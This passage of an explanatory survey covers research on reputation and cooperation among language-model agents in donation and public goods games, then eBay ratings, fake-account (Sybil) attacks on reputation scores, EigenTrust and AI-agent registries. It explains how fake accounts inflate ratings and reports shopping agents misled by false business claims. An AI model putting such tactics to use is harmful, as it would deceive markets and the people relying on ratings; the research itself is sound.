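The ranking changed when each person formed their own opinions. Cooperation dropped almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm, as theory predicts for Stern Judging with private information, but stayed moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm. A designer therefore can't choose the best judge without knowing whether its verdicts will be public.

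GPT-4o's judgements were close to the Simple Standing norm, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good recipient, and this was enough to keep cooperation low.

Pires and colleagues also tried to steer four of the models with extra instructions. When the prompt told them to maximize cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. If reputations are public, image scoring supports less cooperation than Simple Standing, so this shift is counterproductive for a model that starts near Simple Standing.

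In April 2026, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the harder task of judging players in a three-person public goods game. The models judged both contributing and not contributing in each of the six possible situations, 50 times each. When given only the rules, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of not contributing, almost regardless of the other players' reputations.

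Wei and colleagues then added background to the prompt. In one version they explained what the leading eight norms have in common, and in another they stated that the norm had to resist free riders and that not paying can be acceptable. When both co-players were bad, both models more often excused a player who kept their money. But when only one co-player was bad, they excused a good player for keeping their money in only a minority of cases, although the stable rule for groups depends on excusing the player in that situation.

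Suppose Ada keeps her money because Ben is a known free rider. With GPT-5 as the judge, she would usually lose her good reputation, so she would do better to pay, even though Ben would profit. Wei and colleagues call the models overly forgiving. The models are lenient towards people who pay when a free rider benefits, but harsh towards anyone who stops paying. Their leniency matters most when the gains from cooperation are small, because fewer norms are stable then. People in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake about justified refusals.

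### Reasoning models that keep their money

In public goods games without reputations, reasoning models have usually contributed less than standard ones. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested each model 100 times in a one-round game where contributions were doubled and then shared among four players.

| Standard model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
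|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Models in the same row can differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed only 33% of the time.

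Groups of four agents, drawn from GPT-4o and o1, then played ten rounds. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o agents began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 agents 20%. The GPT-4o agents contributed less as the game went on and the o1 agents somewhat more, until the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50%. Within mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740.

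*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, June 2025) gave agents a way to discipline free riders by adapting Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, in which players choose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven agents played for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one token to take three from another player or give another player one.

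| Player | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
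| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every standard model. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, so more reasoning does not always mean contributing less. At the high setting, its agents earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. Their contributions should have left them with about 47.5 each before fines, so fines must have used up more than 10.

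These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models respond to incentives. The o1 agents kept their money in games where they could not benefit from a good reputation. Li and Shirado's main test lasted one round, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new identifiers every round.

A standard model's generosity would not necessarily protect a group. Jung and colleagues also had models play 30 rounds against programmed partners, some generous and some exploitative. Llama-3.1-8B tended to cooperate more with the exploitative ones. Such an agent resembles the unconditional helpers in evolutionary models, who allow free riders to return.

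### Talk, lessons and fines

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (October 2025) formed groups from Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. When each agent could send one word before acting, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. But the game was a stag hunt, in which a player does best to cooperate if everyone else does, so players have no temptation to free-ride once they know the others will cooperate.

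The same models also played a public goods game with fines. The table shows the effect of messages for two multipliers.

| Multiplier | Contributions without messages | With messages | Payoff without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184 | 128 |
| 4 | 55% | 100% | 458 | 480 |

With the lower multiplier, agents contributed more but ended up poorer, because those who promised to cooperate became targets for exploitation and fines. With the higher one, messages worked well. But when four players share a pot that quadruples, each gets back every token they put in, so no one loses by contributing and the dilemma disappears. One-word promises therefore solved coordination problems but not free riding. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the messages described what an agent had already done, which gave agents a reason to behave well.

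Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation. Agents first played a series of simpler games, and after each one Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that the researchers added to the next prompt. Agents that played the full series earned 27.4% less in the final game than agents without training. The early games were short prisoner's dilemmas in which defecting made sense, and agents carried that conclusion into the final game. One DeepSeek agent refused to contribute from the first round because the earlier lessons had led it to expect that everyone would defect.

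The strategic lessons, not the earlier games, lowered the agents' scores. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with vague advice, such as to consider the options carefully, agents earned 251 points, compared with 154 after the strategic lessons and 212 without training. Starting the series with games that reward cooperation might have had a different effect, but they did not test this.

Fines have worked poorly with these agents too. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), Teo compared Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes with people in a ten-round public goods game. The option to fine others raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered those of models of every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

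This may be partly because the models often fined the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more fines. Some people also punish contributors, often in revenge for earlier fines, but the models showed almost no sign of retaliation. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, directed its fines at low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly.

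Teo's results come from a single family of fairly small, older models, and the draft has one author. The results are consistent with the heavy losses from fines among Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini agents. Only societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents clearly did better when fines were available, and those agents hardly ever imposed them.

### Theft and visible wealth

None of these studies lets an agent take another's tokens for its own gain. The closest move is a costly fine. The studies therefore can't show whether language-model agents would rob weak players, or defend them, as some programs in the JHG do.

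In Vallinder and Hughes's game, the prompt told donors how many units the recipient held, and Zhu and colleagues' donors could also see remaining resources. Neither team reports whether agents gave more to richer recipients. This would be hard to tell from their existing records, because an agent's wealth depended on its past gifts and on whether it had just had a turn to receive. To find out, researchers would have to assign wealth at random, as Hackel and Zaki did with people.

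### Wording, memory and copies

The newest models in these studies are from 2025, so the exact percentages may already be outdated. Three objections to the broader findings would remain even with newer models.

Small changes in wording can alter the results. Jung and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best move in a single round may not bring the highest total score. This widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners from 53 to 80 percentage points. In Teo's game, the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt called the fines "punishment" and 5.9 when it called them "points", although the payoffs were identical. In Pires and colleagues' study, most models' verdicts also varied somewhat with the gender or cultural background that a name suggested, and more with the setting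 of the story. Rankings of models based on one prompt are therefore weak evidence.

Models may also recall famous games instead of reasoning about the one they are given. To prevent this, Li and Shirado did not tell their agents that the public goods game would repeat, and Wei and colleagues called the two moves X and Y. But the payoffs alone can identify a well-known game. Teo found that the largest Qwen model contributed more when the prompt described a game without a fixed end, but almost never contributed less in a round announced as the last. It seems to have responded to a familiar type of game without working out what the final round implied.

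Wei and colleagues' test is harder to pass from memory because their rule for groups was new. Neither model consistently arrived at that rule. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models did adjust to how much the future mattered, but textbooks describe that principle too. Gossip also raised payoffs in their investment game and simulated market, which suggests that its benefit does not depend on the models recognizing the donation game.

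The third objection is that many of these populations consist of copies of one model, which may find it easier to guess what the others will do. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52% of the time. Copies also vary less in their choices than people do. Teo found that a single configuration of the model produced about half the spread of human choices, and that pooling many configurations brought the spread close to the human level.

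Populations that mix models would bring back the problem of disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B usually disapproves of helping someone with a bad reputation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually approves. If agents running on each model watched Ada help Ben, who has a bad reputation, the two groups would form opposite opinions of her.

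## Reputation systems in online markets and networks of AI agents

In most of the games so far, each player has one name and keeps it. In an open population, such as an online market, anyone can join under any name. A player can drop a bad reputation by changing names, open extra accounts to praise the first one, trade good ratings with friends, or take revenge on people who give bad ones. Online markets have faced these problems since the 1990s. The problems could be worse among AI agents, because a program can open accounts much faster than a person.

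### What a good record is worth on eBay

On eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller ships, so they need some reason to trust the seller. After a sale, each side can give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating. In the early 2000s, every listing showed the seller's net score, the number of users who had given positive ratings minus the number who had given negative ones.

Sellers with high scores are usually experienced, so they may also write better listings and answer questions faster. Researchers who compare ordinary sales can mistake these advantages for the value of the score. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer in old postcards sell under both his established name, which had a net score above 2,000, and seven new names that started with no ratings. He paired similar lots, and a random device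 determined which lot in each pair he would sell under the established name.

Buyers bought 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. Across the 198 pairs, they were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more for lots under the established name, or about $1.20 more on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with any difference from about −1% to 19%.

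Some of the premium may also have come from bidders' direct experience with the dealer. People who had rated the dealer before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on the established name's lots but only 11% on the new names' lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

A second experiment tested the effect of negative ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and gave each name one or two negative ratings. The dealer then offered 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair listed under a name with negative ratings and the other under a name without. Under the names with negative ratings, 14 lots sold, compared with 16 under the others, and prices did not clearly differ either.

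Buyers had good reason to care about such ratings. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.50% for those with exactly one earlier blemish. But Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which one or two negative ratings barely changed. They cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

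A net score also mixes conduct with popularity. A seller with 1,900 positive ratings and 100 negative ones scores 1,800, while a seller with 50 positive ratings and no negative ones scores 50. The first seller looks far better because more people have bought from them, even though they disappointed one rater in 20 and the second seller disappointed none. The percentage of positive ratings reflects conduct more closely, although it is unreliable for a seller with only a few sales.

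### Inflated ratings and revenge

Resnick and Zeckhauser had found earlier that eBay sellers received negative ratings only about 1% of the time, and buyers about 2%. About half of buyers left a rating. Purely selfish buyers would leave fewer ratings, since writing one takes effort and mostly helps other people.

Such positive records may exaggerate how well sales go if unhappy buyers stay silent. Suppose 5 of a seller's 100 sales go badly. If 49 of the 95 satisfied buyers leave a positive rating and 1 of the 5 unhappy buyers leaves a negative one, 98% of the ratings are positive, although only 95% of the sales went well.

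Fear of revenge is one reason people don't report cheating. When both sides can rate each other, Ada may hesitate to report that Ben cheated her because he could give her a bad rating in return. Her report would help later buyers, but only she would risk revenge. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, note that eBay's founder urged users to give negative ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because users feared retaliation. They also mention a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative rating.

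A market can make revenge harder by hiding both ratings until both sides have submitted them. But this doesn't stop two traders from agreeing in advance to praise each other.

### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation is possible if players can change their names for free. In their model, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

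If players have to keep their names, they can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails if players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect in return. Established players cooperate with one another, so an old name with a good record is worth more than a new one. If players instead threatened to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, a single mistake or malicious player would ruin cooperation for everyone.

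Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and the same number arrive. In a large population without mistakes, established players need to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to deter cheating. On average, a newcomer then loses 0.05 in the first round, while an established player earns 1.06. If Cora defects against a cooperator, she gains an extra 1. She has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, when she would earn 1.11 less because she starts again as a newcomer. Her expected loss is also 1, so cheating gains her nothing.

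The dues hurt honest newcomers and are wasteful, because the newcomer loses 2 each time and the established player gains only 1. In this example, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals would be less efficient, because no one else would gain the value they forgo.

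This result limits where the advice from models with fixed names applies. Nowak and Sigmund found that trusting strangers can be worthwhile, and Kim and Murase's model required players to treat unknown recipients as good. Both results assume that a stranger is really new, or at least can't discard an old record. On eBay, new names received lower prices, which may have served as dues, although Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was large enough to deter cheating.

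An entry fee would replace the dues with an open payment, and newcomers could be trusted at once. It works less well if some players are much richer than others. Suppose rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. In the example above, a fee would have to be worth about 111 points to a poor player to deter a rich player from cheating and buying a new name. But a poor player earns only about 10 points in a lifetime, so none would join.

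Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent name per market. An intermediary checks who is applying, so that nobody gets a second name, but uses encryption to sign the name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Nobody can then connect the name to the person. Trading without such a name gives others a reason to be suspicious. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue names to the people or companies behind them, since an owner can make any number of copies of an agent.

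### Weighting each rating by the rater's own score

Limiting each person to one name would also prevent people from opening extra accounts to praise themselves. Where names are unlimited, a system can instead give less weight to praise from accounts that nobody trusts. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents such a method for file-sharing networks, where some users upload fake or damaged files.

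The method has three steps:

1. Each user subtracts bad downloads from good ones for every partner and treats negative totals as 0.
2. Each user then divides one unit of trust among partners in proportion to these totals, so nobody gains influence by giving out more praise.
3. A user's score is the sum of the trust received from others, with each contribution multiplied by the giver's own score.

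Since each score depends on other scores, the program starts with a guess and repeats the third step until the scores stop changing. It also returns a share a of all trust to a few users whom the designers have chosen to trust in advance:

**new score = (1 − a) × (trust received, weighted by givers' scores) + a × (share of advance trust)**

For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cora are honest agents who trade with one another equally often, and 90% of their trades go well. Fay and Gus are fake accounts with the same owner. They have traded with nobody else and always praise each other. The table compares the share of positive ratings with three versions of the trust score. In the last two columns, Ada is the agent trusted in advance and a is 0.2.

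| | Share of positive ratings | Trust, starting equally from everyone (a = 0) | Trust, starting from Ada | Starting from Ada, after Fay wins some of Cora's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 90% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Cora | 90% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Fay | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Gus | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |

The plain average ranks the fake accounts first. Weighting by the rater's score does not help if every account starts with the same trust, because Fay and Gus keep passing their shares of trust to each other. If all trust starts with Ada, none of it reaches them, because neither Ada nor anyone she trusts has praised them.

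The protection weakens once a fake account has dealt honestly with somebody. In the last column, Cora divides her trust equally among Ada, Ben and Fay. Fay passes all her trust to Gus, who passes it back, so the pair end up with 28% of all trust. Fay would have scored 0.07 if she had opened no second account and rated nobody, so the extra account more than doubled her score.

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, the method worked well against groups that only praised each other. When 40% of users were malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used the trust scores. Honest users uploaded bad files by mistake in 5% of cases, so much of that 10% was not due to the attack. Malicious users did more damage when they supplied genuine files half the time. In a network where they made up 20 of 73 users, this raised the share of fake downloads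 to 28%.

These simulations also show how a score based on conduct can become a measure of popularity. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest users in which everyone downloaded from whoever had the highest score. The leader received more requests, earned more good ratings and pulled further ahead, until one user was on course to supply nearly every file it had. A different user took the lead in each run, so the leader's success was largely luck.

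They avoided this by having users choose sources at random, favoring those with higher scores, and by reserving a 10% chance for users with a score of 0. The busiest user they highlight then handled only 8% of downloads, and fake files were no more common than before. The reserved chance also let newcomers earn a reputation.

### Which scores resist fake accounts

Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that the starting point matters for any score, not just EigenTrust's. They proved that a score that responds to ratings at all can't resist fake accounts if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on which account is which. A plain average is symmetric, and so is a trust score that starts equally from everyone.

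An attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose Gus's owner opens accounts that rate one another exactly as Ada, Ben and Cora do. A symmetric score must give each copy the same value as the original. If Ada has the highest score in the real network, her copy has it too.

Some asymmetric scores avoid this by measuring trust from the viewpoint of a particular agent. One is maximum flow, which treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and measures how much trust can flow from Ada to another account. If Cora has given Fay 3 points of trust and no other honest agent has given her any, Fay's score cannot exceed 3, however highly other fake accounts rate her.

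Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that this is not enough. (A "Sybil" is a fake extra account.) No fake can score higher than Fay, but she can vouch for 100 others, each of which may also score 3. If other agents help anyone with a score of 3, the accounts' owner receives help 101 times. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total score of all an attacker's accounts with the score the attacker's real work would have earned. An attack is especially dangerous if this ratio can grow without limit as the attacker adds accounts.

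They also report that someone can attack a personalized version of PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results, by creating a single fake account and exchanging heavy praise with it. Fay and Gus praised each other this way in the example above, where EigenTrust with one trusted agent works much like personalized PageRank.

Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, also considers personalized scores necessary for full protection. But if each agent's scores start from its own friends, agents can disagree about a third party, which undermines norms like Stern Judging. A shared list of trusted agents keeps reputations public, but it gives whoever draws up the list a great deal of power, and the method fails if an attacker gets onto the list.

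Many reputation systems are protected only by secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious, according to Christiano (2016). *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* proposes a system that limits the damage each malicious user can do, even under very pessimistic assumptions. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes, and the worst-case loss per user does not grow with the size of the population. Christiano's example is a game of favours in which players can hardly tell when someone has done one, a harder setting than most donation games. The result is a mathematical proof, and the paper does not test the system in a working market.

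Fake accounts can distort measures of inequality too. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that people can manipulate many common measures this way, including the Gini index. If one player holds 900 tokens and another holds 100, the index is 0.4. If the richer player splits the 900 tokens equally over nine accounts, there seem to be ten equal players and the index falls to 0. A population of agents can therefore look fair because its richest owner has the most accounts.

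### Registries, markets and votes for AI agents

In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and colleagues proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The standard has three registries. One gives each agent an identity, one stores ratings from the agent's clients, and one records checks by independent validators. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026.

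The reputation registry stores ratings but lets others decide how to combine them. Owners may not rate their own agents, but they can do so from another account. The designers acknowledge that fake accounts can inflate reputations. In the early 2026 version, anyone who asks the registry for a summary score has to list the raters to include. The score is therefore only as reliable as that list, just as EigenTrust's scores depend on its choice of trusted users.

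The registry can hold very different kinds of information in the same format. The designers' examples include how often an agent is online, how often it completes tasks successfully, and how much revenue it has earned. The first two describe conduct, although reliable service does not show that an agent treats others fairly. Revenue measures popularity, since an agent can earn a lot by serving people well, by cheating them, or by trading with its owner's other accounts.

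A registered identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so someone could buy a good record without earning it. In a model by Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick describe, trade in names makes reputations less informative but not worthless. An owner can also keep the identity but replace the language model behind it, so that the old ratings describe a different agent from the current one.

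Researchers can't tell from the number of registered agents whether the ratings improve anyone's behaviour. To find out, they could repeat the eBay experiment by offering the same agent's services under an established identity and a new one. They would also need to check whether agents with more to lose cheat less.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere built a simulated market in which language-model agents shop for customers and sell for businesses. They let some businesses make false claims about their credentials or their number of satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted this manipulation, but two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, paid more to the manipulative businesses. A business could therefore gain merely by claiming to be popular. The shopping agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded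 speed over quality.

Votes on social networks are less direct evidence of conduct. On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, AI agents post, comment and vote on each other's contributions. A vote shows that an account liked a post, not that the post's author kept a promise or helped anyone. Even honest votes can reflect early luck, as in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with random up-votes.

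The number of accounts on Moltbook was also a poor guide to the number of independent voters. In February 2026, the security company Wiz found an exposed database that listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. If each account has one vote, an owner with 88 agents can outvote 87 people with one agent each.
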